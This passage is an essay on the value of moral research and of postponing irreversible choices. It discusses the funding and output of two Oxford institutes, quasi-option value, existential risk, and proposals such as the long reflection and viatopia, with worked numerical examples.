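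The comparison is loose. The £300 million was only about 0.015% of Britain's national product, but it leaves out the salaries that universities pay philosophers from other income. The bound is probably high enough to hold despite such errors. A commenter on Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a forum post about an Oxford institute that had just closed, guessed that all academic philosophy costs around $1 billion, a sixtieth of the bound. A low total doesn't show that more spending would be worthwhile, though, because that depends on what another few million dollars would buy.

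### The Global Priorities Institute

Global priorities research, which asks how to do as much good as possible with limited resources, is the nearest thing to a deliberate purchase of moral information. The Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford did this research in philosophy, economics and psychology from 2018 to July 2025. It also tried to interest academics elsewhere in the same questions.

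Open Philanthropy lists six awards to the Global Priorities Institute, totaling $17.6 million. The institute's report for 2018–19 lists another £3 million from private donors. Its documented funding is therefore at least $21 million.

Open Philanthropy expected the first award, of £2.4 million over five years, to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. That is about £160,000 a year for each fellow. The Global Priorities Institute's *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, a job advertisement, offered a salary of £41,526 to £49,553, so a fellow's pay was probably less than a third of the total cost per fellow.

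By the time it closed, the institute listed five books and more than 150 papers. It had also held 20 workshops and run a summer programme for early-career researchers. Its economics trainees had gone on to places such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. Dividing the money by the number of papers gives about $130,000 per paper, but the list includes work by outside scholars whom the institute may not have paid.

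Some of the papers, such as those that estimate the cost of detecting asteroids or project birth rates, don't provide moral information. The core of the list is about a hundred philosophy papers, some forty of them on future generations. One of the books is *Moral Uncertainty*, so the institute partly produced the method for valuing moral information.

In its first full year, the institute chose longtermism as its main focus. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended a strong version, which holds that in a wide range of decisions, the best option is among the few with the best expected effects on the very distant future. Their colleague Christian Tarsney examined whether such effects are too hard to predict. Another colleague, Andreas Mogensen, argued that even if Greaves and MacAskill were right about which options are best, they hadn't shown that people ought to choose them.

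In the earlier example, a $20 million programme gave the foundation head a 90% reliable answer about hens. The institute spent about the same amount and produced a large body of arguments on several sides of many questions. A funder may learn from reading them and still be no closer to a decision.

The institute gave no reason for closing in its final statement. Open Philanthropy's last listed awards date from October 2023, but that doesn't show that the money ran out, since such grants can cover several years and the institute had other donors.

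### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute, an older institute in the same Oxford faculty, had money it couldn't spend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding. This funding was a small part of the entrepreneur James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to the university, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers it faces, so moral philosophy was only part of its work, alongside AI and pandemics.

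The Future of Humanity Institute produced 40 journal papers and five books in its first two years. But Sandberg (2024), in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, admits that researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to cover costs. Larger donations later eased that problem. Open Philanthropy had granted the institute over $20 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. One of these grants, £13.3 million in 2018, was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. Much of it went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to hire people and then stopped the institute from hiring at all.

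The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its former staff disagree about who was to blame. Carrick Flynn, who once needed 308 emails to get a small approved grant into the institute's account, wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom's poor handling of relations with the faculty was the biggest cause. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. Whoever was at fault, a funder has to allow for the chance that a university won't let researchers use the money.

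### Who does the work now

With both Oxford institutes gone, some of this work continues at independent organisations such as Forethought, where MacAskill now works on how the far future could go well. Rethink Priorities, another of these organisations, has a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026. Davis (2025), its co-founder and chief executive, expected it to spend $825,000 in 2025, about a seventh of its spending, on its worldview investigations team, which studies moral and other questions that cut across causes. Most of the rest went on global health, animal welfare and running the organisation.

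Coefficient Giving had a worldview investigations team of its own, but it wound down in late 2025 as its members left for other jobs.

### From paper to decision

New terms are much easier to trace to an institute than changed decisions are. One commenter on Pablo's post credited the Future of Humanity Institute with fourteen ideas, including existential risk, information hazards (true information that could do harm if it spread) and moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that both sides prefer.

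The Global Priorities Institute's papers on strong longtermism came too late to explain why funders began spending heavily on preventing catastrophes that could affect all future generations. The institute began releasing working papers in September 2019, and Open Philanthropy had made its £13.3 million grant to the Future of Humanity Institute the year before. Bostrom had already published a version of the main idea in 2003, and Nick Beckstead wrote his 2013 doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future. Beckstead then went to work for Open Philanthropy, where he investigated its first grant to the Global Priorities Institute. Funders may get moral ideas more from the people they hire than from papers.

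Greaves and MacAskill may still have persuaded other donors, or given existing ones more confidence, but showing this would take evidence from the donors themselves. Public attention is easier to document. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Precipice*, a popular book on existential risk, in 2020. The following year Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted him in a speech to the United Nations. The work therefore reached a head of government, though the quotation isn't evidence that he did anything differently because of it.

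Rethink Priorities' estimates of animals' capacity for welfare raise the same difficulty. Davis names them among the organisation's most influential work. He also writes that in 2025 the organisation enabled major funders "to more confidently deploy almost $10M" in grants for farmed animals in the European Union. The funders might have made the same grants with less confidence. Davis links the money to meetings where animal groups agreed on strategy, which were separate from the welfare estimates. Open Philanthropy was already funding campaigns against cages in early 2016, two years before Rethink Priorities existed.

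The estimates could still have changed how funders divide money between hens, fish and shrimp. To find out, a funder would need to record how it ranks its options before seeing the estimates and again afterwards. This would cost almost nothing and provide better evidence than an organisation's own account of its influence in an appeal for donations.

### Building an estimate

Funders don't always work out what research like this is worth before paying for it. For its 2020 award to the Global Priorities Institute, Open Philanthropy pooled the judgements of a committee to set the amount. A rough calculation would at least show which judgements matter most:

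Net value = k × R × (p × g − q × l) − C

C is the cost of the research, and R is the money that would move if the research changed funders' minds. The chance of a change made for good reasons that improves their giving is p, and the gain per dollar moved is g; the chance of a mistaken change is q, and the loss per dollar moved is l. The chance that the change wouldn't have happened without this research is k. Gains and losses are in dollars, valued at the good they did in their old use, so a gain of $1 means a dollar does twice as much good as before.

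The following illustrative case is for an institute the size of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). Only the cost figure comes from GPI's records, and it is a minimum.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $21 million | Documented funding |
| Money moved (R) | $300 million | Assumed |
| Chance of a sound change (p) | 10% | Assumed |
| Gain per dollar (g) | $1, if the new use is twice as good | Assumed |
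| Chance of a mistaken change (q) | 5% | Assumed |
| Loss per dollar (l) | $0.50, if the new use is half as good | Assumed |
| Chance it wouldn't have happened anyway (k) | 50% | Assumed |

The expected benefit is 0.5 × $300 million × (0.1 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.5), or $11.25 million. That is 54 cents for every dollar spent, so on these numbers the institute wasn't worth its cost. It would have had to move $560 million to break even.

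Other equally defensible assumptions reverse the result. If a sound change multiplies the good each dollar does by ten, as MacAskill and colleagues think it could, and a mistaken one divides it by ten, the benefit rises to about $128 million, or six times the cost. But if a sound change only doubles the good each dollar does, a mistaken one halves it, and mistaken changes are twice as likely as sound ones, the benefit falls to zero. The estimate depends mostly on g and on the balance between p and q, and the institute's list of publications provides little evidence about either.

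A funder could also pay for a single fellow, which would cost about $830,000 for four years at the rate implied by the first award. If one fellow had the same chances of changing a funder's mind, the work would break even by moving $22 million. A single fellow's chances are probably smaller, but a foundation that knows which moral question its next grant depends on could hire someone to study only that question.

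### Interested parties

The people who supply these numbers often have a stake in them. MacAskill was on the Global Priorities Institute's staff when he and his co-authors called further normative research one of the most important moral priorities of the time. Anyone can check their arithmetic, but their stake is a reason to want someone else's estimates of p and q. Outsiders could estimate how often research changes a funder's mind, but whether the change was an improvement is itself a moral question, so no judge of that is entirely neutral.

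Funding might also bias researchers toward the conclusions their funders favor. Researchers and funders in this field have been close. Beckstead investigated the institute's first grant and later published a paper with one of its philosophers. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2024) describes the institute as having a similar mission to the charity's and sharing its office space. Open Philanthropy made its last awards to the institute from its budget for global catastrophic risks, and one of the questions the institute studied was how much such risks matter.

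The institute nevertheless published criticism of views that its funders found attractive. David Thorstad, one of its research fellows, wrote papers arguing that advocates had overstated the value of reducing existential risk. In *Blog update*, written while he was still there, he introduced a blog about the parts of effective altruism he disliked. Funders seem to have had more influence over which questions the institute's researchers studied than over their answers. But if there are forty papers on future generations and very few on, say, what people owe their families, a reader may think the first question matters more simply because she has read more about it.

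Research findings may also go unused. Davis concedes that even rigorous research has limited influence without outreach and the right partners. Working inside a funder doesn't guarantee influence either. In 2025 Coefficient Giving closed a team it had set up to compare ways of reducing catastrophic risks, because its leaders didn't think the team was on course to answer their most important questions.

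MacAskill and colleagues can reply that moral philosophy's value comes from rare successes, so most projects will probably achieve little. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test. If each institute has a 10% chance of soundly changing a major funder's mind, nine in ten will never do so. Seven years without a clear success should therefore lower a supporter's confidence only slightly, and should not make a sceptic more hopeful.

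## The value of postponing irreversible choices

Moral research is slow, and people often have to act before it is finished. This matters most when they can't undo their actions. In the 1970s, economists studying natural areas worked out the value of keeping an irreversible choice open.

### Quasi-option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to log a redwood forest or keep it for recreation. Logging is irreversible, but people who leave the forest standing can still log it later. If they expect to learn more about its value, waiting has an extra benefit that a comparison of average costs and benefits misses. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value. In a similar result published the same year, Claude Henry showed that someone who expects to learn more before making later choices should take a less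 irreversible position now.

In a worked example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a forest may contain valuable genetic information. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. People who wait until they know can get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, so waiting is better than committing now to keep the forest forever. Whether waiting is also better than clearing the forest at once depends on the numbers.

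The same reasoning applies to moral doubt. Suppose the foundation head could pay to wipe out a species of parasitic fly whose maggots eat wild deer alive, and nobody could bring the species back. The project is worth 100 on a theory that counts only suffering, and −60 on a theory that values species for their own sake. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both. These figures assume that the theories share a scale. She has credence 0.5 in each theory, so acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. If she could first find out for certain which theory is true, she would go ahead only if it was the one that counts only suffering, and the expected value would be 0.5 × 100 = 50.

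Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that amounts to this when waiting has no other cost:

Quasi-option value = E[max(act, don't act)] − max(E[act], E[don't act])

This is again the value of perfect information, here 50 − 20 = 30. Good's theorem implies that it can't be negative.

Quasi-option value does not depend on a dislike of risk, though it is easy to mistake for one. Economists had already used "option value" for something that does depend on risk aversion and can be negative. The foundation head in this example is not averse to risk, since she compares only averages. If she expected to learn nothing more, her quasi-option value would be zero and she should go ahead. A cautious person who gave losses double weight would score the project at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10, and would refuse it even if nobody would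 ever learn anything more.

Quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting, either. Suppose acting now would bring her an extra 40 units whichever theory is true, and she would miss out on them by waiting. Acting now is then worth 60 and waiting 50. Learning would still add 30 to the value of waiting, but she should act now, so the right to postpone is worth nothing to her. Fisher treated the value of learning and the value of the right to postpone as equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning if one waits from the net value of waiting.

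Economists have few estimates of how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. It seemed much larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Respondents valued the chance to learn for another year at more than three-quarters of what they would pay for the cleanup.

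### How reliable the answer must be

The foundation head won't get a certain answer about the fly. If an inquiry is right with probability r whichever theory is true, and she follows its verdict, waiting for it is worth:

0.5 × r × 100 − 0.5 × (1 − r) × 60 = 80r − 30

This is more than 20 only if r is above 0.625. Below that, the project would be worth doing even after a verdict against it, so she would go ahead whatever she learned.

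She may also lose the project by waiting, perhaps because a government withdraws its permission. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* recommends asking to what extent a similar action taken later could achieve similar benefits with similarly low harms. If the chance of losing the project altogether is p, waiting is worth (1 − p) times as much.

| Reliability (r) | Value of waiting if the project stays available | Chance of losing the project that cancels the gain |
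|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 42 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 34 | 41% |
| 0.7 | 26 | 23% |
| 0.625 | 20 | 0% |

The dispute about the fly is between broad theories, and for such disputes the record of moral philosophy supports an r of at most about 0.67. With r at 0.67, waiting is worth 23.6, and a 15% chance of losing the project would cancel the gain. The case for delay is therefore weaker than the figure of 50 suggests, unless later researchers will be much more reliable. It also depends on somebody doing the research in the meantime, as it did for a funder saving money to give later.

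### Survival as an open choice

Human extinction is the most extreme irreversible outcome. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that people may be badly confused about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He concludes that people should prevent existential catastrophes, which include extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could achieve.

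A simpler version of the argument concerns extinction alone. Someone who doubts that humanity's future will be good, for example because she thinks that suffering matters far more than happiness, might still want humanity to survive for now. Later generations with more moral and factual knowledge could decide whether to settle space or stop expanding, but extinction can't be reversed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) consider this reasoning in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* as one part of their case for reducing the risk. They conclude that the option to decide later adds little to that case, because they expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people today.

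In *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Oswald-Drummond makes the same objection. People in a terrible future probably won't have the power or the motivation to reflect carefully and stop it, and if they did, the future probably wouldn't be so terrible. Even well-meaning people might be unable to act together. For example, if they settle distant stars before reflecting together, the distances could make later coordination very hard.

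Suppose that if humanity survives, its future has an even chance of being worth 100 or −60, compared with 0 for extinction. If nobody could change course, survival would have an expected value of 20. Let s be the chance that people in a bad future would recognise the problem and change course in time to raise that future's value to 0. The expected value of survival is then 20 + 30s, so the option to change course adds at most 30.

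Suppose that half of all possible futures contain people who are careful and powerful enough to use the option. If those futures are as likely to be bad as good, s is 0.5 and the option adds 15. But careful people tend to make futures good. If nine-tenths of the futures that contain them are good, s is only 0.1 and the option adds 3.

The objection works less well for futures that are bad because decent people have made a moral mistake. They might fill space with happy lives, for example, and later discover that the small amount of suffering among those lives outweighs everything else. Such people could well change course. The following figures are invented, but they separate the two kinds of bad future:

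| Why the future is bad | Chance of such a future | Chance that people change course | Value the option adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel or indifferent agents control it | 40% | 5% | 1.2 |
| Careful people are mistaken about ethics | 10% | 60% | 3.6 |

Three-quarters of the option's value comes from the less likely kind. People could also misuse the option by abandoning a good future. If there were a 5% chance of that in each good future, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5, and only 2.3 of the 4.8 would remain. Shifting five percentage points of probability from cruel futures to good ones would add about 7.6, more than three times as much. This supports Oswald-Drummond's recommendation to put some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. (He explicitly rejects the conclusion that anyone should consider increasing the risk of extinction, and in this example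 survival is worth 20 even without the option.)

Lukas Gloor, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, makes a similar objection but still thinks that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important. Later generations might discover considerations that nobody has thought of, including some that change which risks of suffering look worst.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to Bostrom's own argument, because he doesn't think survival is enough. He wants humanity to gain much better judgement and a much greater ability to coordinate without corrupting its values, and he counts a permanently cruel future as an existential catastrophe. But his argument gives much less support to the plan of preventing extinction now and leaving the ethics until later.

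Even careful reflection by others may not reassure someone whose values differ from theirs. One commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post imagined machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips, but first stop to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. An option is most valuable to the person who will decide how to use it, because anyone who leaves the decision to others has to trust their values as well as their reasoning.

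### What waiting costs

Waiting to spread through space might seem to lose an enormous amount of value. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of the total, so it would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of never getting there by more than one percentage point. (*Astronomical waste*, an online reference entry, notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss from never expanding instead of the loss from expanding late.)

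By the same arithmetic, a thousand-year delay for moral inquiry would lose one part in a million, and would be worthwhile if the inquiry raised the expected value of the future by more than that. Even very unreliable inquiry might do so. But this assumes the delay is otherwise harmless, and the risk of disaster in the meantime could be a far greater loss. Bostrom's 2013 paper mentions a British government review of climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. At that rate, the chance of extinction is 9.5% within a century and 63% within a thousand years. This risk counts against delay only to the extent that going ahead would reduce it, for instance by spreading people across many planets.

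The estimate of waste also depends on counting the happiness of people who might never exist. On a view that counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway, the trillions of possible lives lost to delay don't matter, but people now alive may die of old age before technology can help them. Bostrom says that someone with this view has to balance speed against safety. So anyone who wants to wait until she knows whether possible people count can't calculate how much would be lost by waiting without first assuming an answer to that question.

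Delay also harms those who are already suffering. While the foundation head thinks about the fly, its maggots keep eating deer. Suppose each year of delay permanently reduces the project's value by 5 units if suffering is what matters. Waiting n years for an 80% reliable answer is then worth 34 − 2n, because there is a 40% chance that she will correctly go ahead with a project that is now worth 5n less. She should wait at most seven years.

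People who benefit from a wrong can also use deliberation as an excuse for continuing it. In 1792 the British House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade, but only gradually, and the trade remained legal until 1807. Enslaved people suffered nearly all the harm from that delay and had no vote on it.

### When inaction is irreversible

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever option people can reverse, which isn't always doing nothing. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every decision is irreversible in some sense, since time runs in only one direction. In his main example, climate change, a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could never recover, but some of the greenhouse gases released in the meantime will stay in the air for centuries. The judge Richard Posner compares early emissions cuts to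 buying an option, because they make it cheaper to stop the warming later. Sunstein agrees that waiting makes sense only if it loses little, but adds that the cuts have irreversible costs too, so a government has to compare the likely losses on both sides.

Efforts to keep humanity's options open can also close some of them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a choice about whether to accept a strong world government. The government would reduce the risk of extinction from engineered diseases this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less moral diversity, lowering the value of the future by 5%. If survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Someone who always minimised the risk of catastrophe would still accept it.

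Sometimes people can act now and still reverse the action later. Suppose the foundation head could keep a colony of the flies in a laboratory and release them again, and that doing so would leave her with a loss of 10 on either theory. If she wipes out the wild flies now and then follows an 80% reliable verdict, the project is worth 78 on average if suffering is what matters and −20 if species matter for their own sake. The average across the two theories is 29, compared with 20 for acting irreversibly and 34 for waiting. If waiting has more than about a 15% chance of losing the project, she should act now and keep the colony.

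Legislators can do something similar by adding a clause that makes a law or treaty expire unless they renew it. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends such clauses for major agreements, especially those on the rights of digital beings and the use of resources in space, along with a temporary ban on claiming those resources. Such a clause is easy to write, but it keeps the choice open only if whoever holds power when the agreement expires is willing to let it lapse.

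## Proposals for a long period of reflection before humanity shapes the far future

Some philosophers want humanity to put off its largest irreversible choices, such as how to settle space, until it has spent centuries or longer working out what is valuable. The case for waiting depends on how much humanity would lose by making these choices based on the values people have now.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that humanity, even if it survives, would probably lose most of what it could have achieved. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes this century, and that the future, if it does, will be 10% as good as the best one it could realistically reach. (MacAskill's own estimates are close to these.) Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if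 humanity survives would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill admits that the second task is probably harder to make progress on, so he claims only that the two are roughly equal priorities.

### Why a happy future could still fall short

The low figure for the future's value comes from two essays that MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse. The first, "No Easy Eutopia", describes a future that most people would call a utopia, in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with no war and hardly any suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could still have only a tiny fraction of the best future's value, because a single moral mistake can lose most of that value.

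Population ethics provides an example. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and makes the world worse if it is below that level. Suppose the critical level is 20, and humanity can use its resources in one of two ways. The values below are in billions of points of wellbeing.

| Future | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
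|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at level 100 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 10 trillion people at level 10 | 100,000 | −100,000 |

Choosing the smaller population loses 99% of the available value if the total view is right, while choosing the larger one is far worse than extinction if the critical-level view is right. People in either future would have lives worth living, so they might never notice a mistake.

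Suppose the decision-makers give each view a credence of 0.5 and count a point of wellbeing equally on both. Under MEC, the smaller population is worth 900 and the larger one 0, so they should choose the smaller. If they could first learn for certain which view is right, the expected value would rise to 50,400. An inquiry would improve on choosing now if its reliability r were above about 0.505, and at 0.6 it would raise the expected value to about 10,400. The foundation head needed an r of 0.728 because she started out 99% sure of one answer. For disputes between broad theories, the record of moral philosophy supported an r of 0.5 to 0.67, so even fairly weak inquiry could be very valuable here.

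Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible mistakes, including mistakes about how to treat digital minds, what wellbeing consists of and who should own the resources of space. They suggest modelling the future's value as a product of factors, so that one low factor makes the whole product low. In a simple version, five independent factors each get a random score between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% scores 0.48.

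The model's results depend heavily on the factors being independent. If a society that handled one question well handled all five equally well, the average score would be about 0.17, and a future at the 75th percentile would score 0.24. Successes are probably correlated to some degree, because openness to argument helps with many questions at once. This correlation makes the default future look better than the simple version implies. It is also a reason to improve how society reflects in general instead of working on one question at a time.

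Moral views differ on how rare good futures are. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if many likely futures come close to the best one, and fussy if very few do. A view on which value grows in proportion to resources is fussy, because humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, and even an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

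A view that puts an upper limit on value isn't necessarily easygoing. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small for the limit to matter. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and the view totals goods and bads separately, tiny amounts of bad become decisive. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars could lose half the achievable value by using one part in 10²² of its resources for harm. To be easygoing, a view has to put a low limit on humanity's contribution and subtract the bads from the goods before applying it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a view implausible too, because it implies that if vast amounts of suffering and happiness balanced exactly, the future would be no better than extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great.

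Fussy views have a consequence that many people will find just as hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by gambles, so a future has less than half the value of the best one if it is worse than a coin toss between the best one and extinction. On a fussy view, that coin toss can therefore be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They accept that the gamble can be better, but make no claim about whether anybody may choose it. One can reasonably count this consequence as evidence against fussy views. They also set aside views on which futures can't be given numerical values, and they suspect that most people today hold no view on which they can. Their argument therefore establishes high stakes for an important family of theories, but not for everyone's values.

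### The long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill proposed the long reflection as a way to avoid such mistakes. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda describes it as a long period in which civilisation, perhaps with improved minds, devotes itself to working out what is ultimately valuable. According to the agenda, such a period might be warranted before an irreversible decision like whether to spread to the stars.

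MacAskill gave more detail in two interviews, which MichaelA (2020) excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would also have far greater technology and knowledge than now, and might already have dealt with problems such as poverty. Then perhaps ten billion people would debate what matters. While they did, they wouldn't settle other stars, steer civilisation in one direction or commit to a single method of doing ethics.

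They also wouldn't tell an obedient AI to find out what is right and do it. MacAskill called that "quite a reckless thing to do", even though he is sympathetic to moral realism. He preferred that AI systems supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences while people made the judgements. People might hand over decisions gradually, possibly over a very long time.

Suggested lengths vary widely. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the institute's agenda, and thousands or millions of years from the researcher Wei Dai. MacAskill mentioned 10,000 years in one interview and perhaps a million in the other. He justified these figures by arguing that the delay would lose little, not by estimating how long the questions would take to answer. On Bostrom's assumption that people could use the galaxies for a billion years, a million-year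 wait would lose 0.1% of the total.

### Objections to a long wait

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) says he thinks the downsides would be far greater. He points out that many small local choices can add up, within a few decades, to changes too expensive to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

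This is a strong objection to a ban on all irreversible change. But MacAskill mainly wanted people not to settle other star systems, and Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for limited times. Spacecraft are also easier to monitor than social customs. Still, a 10,000-year ban would require someone able to stop every launch throughout that time, and they could use that power for other purposes.

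Defenders can reply that the alternatives may be worse, since economic competition could also produce values nobody wants. The strength of this reply depends on how much reflection would achieve. Suppose reflection would raise the value of the future from 10% to 20% of the best possible, but might instead leave humanity permanently stuck in a state worth almost nothing by comparison. It is then worth attempting if the chance of getting stuck is below 50%. If reflection would raise the value only to 12%, a one in six chance of getting stuck would cancel the gain.

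Felix Stocker and Hanson also objected, according to an EA Forum summary, that almost eliminating the risk of extinction would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. These are the same decisions that people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. For example, creating a world government strong enough to prevent every engineered plague would already settle much of the question of who holds power.

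A defender could answer that some safety measures close off far fewer options than others. Stockpiling vaccines, for example, doesn't commit anyone to a form of government. That is a good reason to prefer such measures, but they probably won't reduce the risk to almost nothing. People would then have to accept some danger to keep their options open, and safety and reflection would no longer be separate stages.

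A forum post, *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, argues that a society that stopped growing would also think less well. In war and commerce, people suffer for misunderstanding the world. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are pleasant to believe or because believers shame anyone who doubts them, and a false orthodoxy could take hold. If people could get richer only at others' expense, they would also use moral arguments to win fights over resources.

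The post mentions Japan's long isolation, which its author thinks produced no great advance. That example is doubtful, since the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants there in about 1683, a decade before Leibniz did in Europe. Competition also corrects some errors much better than others. Armies have a reason to fix bad maps because bad maps lose battles, but military competition gives countries no such reason to stop keeping hens in cages. The post also acknowledges that it criticizes a version of the proposal with harsh limits on growth, which may not be what MacAskill meant.

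Its criticism of his safeguards is more convincing. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggested that fairly free migration would provide evidence about which societies are better. He also suggested limiting the population of any one country so that no culture could dominate the rest. But if a popular country reached its limit, people could no longer show their preference for it by moving there. And a society might attract migrants by living off its neighbours rather than by being good.

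The post recommends reflecting while the economy grows and people settle space. This avoids stagnation but gives up the protection against spreading a mistake across the galaxy. One commenter argued that people often become devoted altruists because they see urgent suffering around them, so people reflecting in a prosperous world with no emergencies might form different values.

### Viatopia and shorter pauses

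MacAskill has since moved to a broader goal. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) introduces viatopia, a state of society that isn't ideal itself but is on track for a near-best future. A long reflection is one form it could take. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will help.

He contrasts this with designing a utopia, which people in every generation have done badly, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks fixing problems one at a time won't be enough during the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain), because many huge problems would arise together. A viatopia would have things that help with almost any goal, such as wealth, knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures open and help better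 arguments win over time.

The list is provisional, and wealth and technology help people with bad goals too. MacAskill also wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which again raises Hanson's worry about a regime that never ends. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, because the convention locked in a way of deliberating instead of a particular outcome. But it also barred Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808, which shows that people who design a process can build their own moral mistakes into it.

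A viatopia might not take centuries to reach. In an online exchange with Wei Dai about slowing down AI, MacAskill argued that extra time has diminishing returns. If the value of time rises with the logarithm of its length, extending a period of rapid AI progress from six months to a year gains as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier. He suspects that returns diminish even faster, because even a short delay keeps people from being taken by surprise.

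Dai replied that returns might increase at first if humanity fails unless it solves all of several problems. In his example, each problem has a 50% chance of being solved without a pause, and every ten years of pause halves the remaining chance of failure.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
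| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade adds half as much as the first, but with four it adds slightly more than the first. MacAskill's own model has the same structure, since it treats the future's value as a product of factors. If reaching a very good future means getting many things right, he has less reason to expect a short pause to achieve most of the gain. Dai adds that a long pause would leave time to enhance human intelligence, which could speed up everything after it.

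A short pause could still matter if people used it to arrange a longer one. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) first describes a harmful version of this process, in which a government uses a short time in power to stay in power for longer. Reflection could grow in the same way if, as in the post's example, the country leading in AI paused frontier development for one month and had time to consider whether to extend the pause. That month would be worth much more than thirty days of thought, provided that the leaders spent it reflecting and their rivals didn't use it to catch up.

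### Whether people would find the answer and act on it

More time helps only if people use it to reach better values and then act on them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether most people with power would do both under good conditions. They call this outcome widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It requires people to want whatever is best, even if it isn't what they now favour. An environmentalist lacks that motive if they would keep protecting forests after learning that something else mattered more.

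People already agree widely about the value of health, wealth and freedom, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is poor evidence that their moral views will converge later. These things are useful for almost any goal. Once people have plenty of them, they will turn to what they value for its own sake, and a life designed for the greatest pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy preferences. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more.

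Past moral progress is limited evidence too. Much of it happened because people who suffered wrongs campaigned against them. Hens and people who don't exist yet can't campaign, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain.

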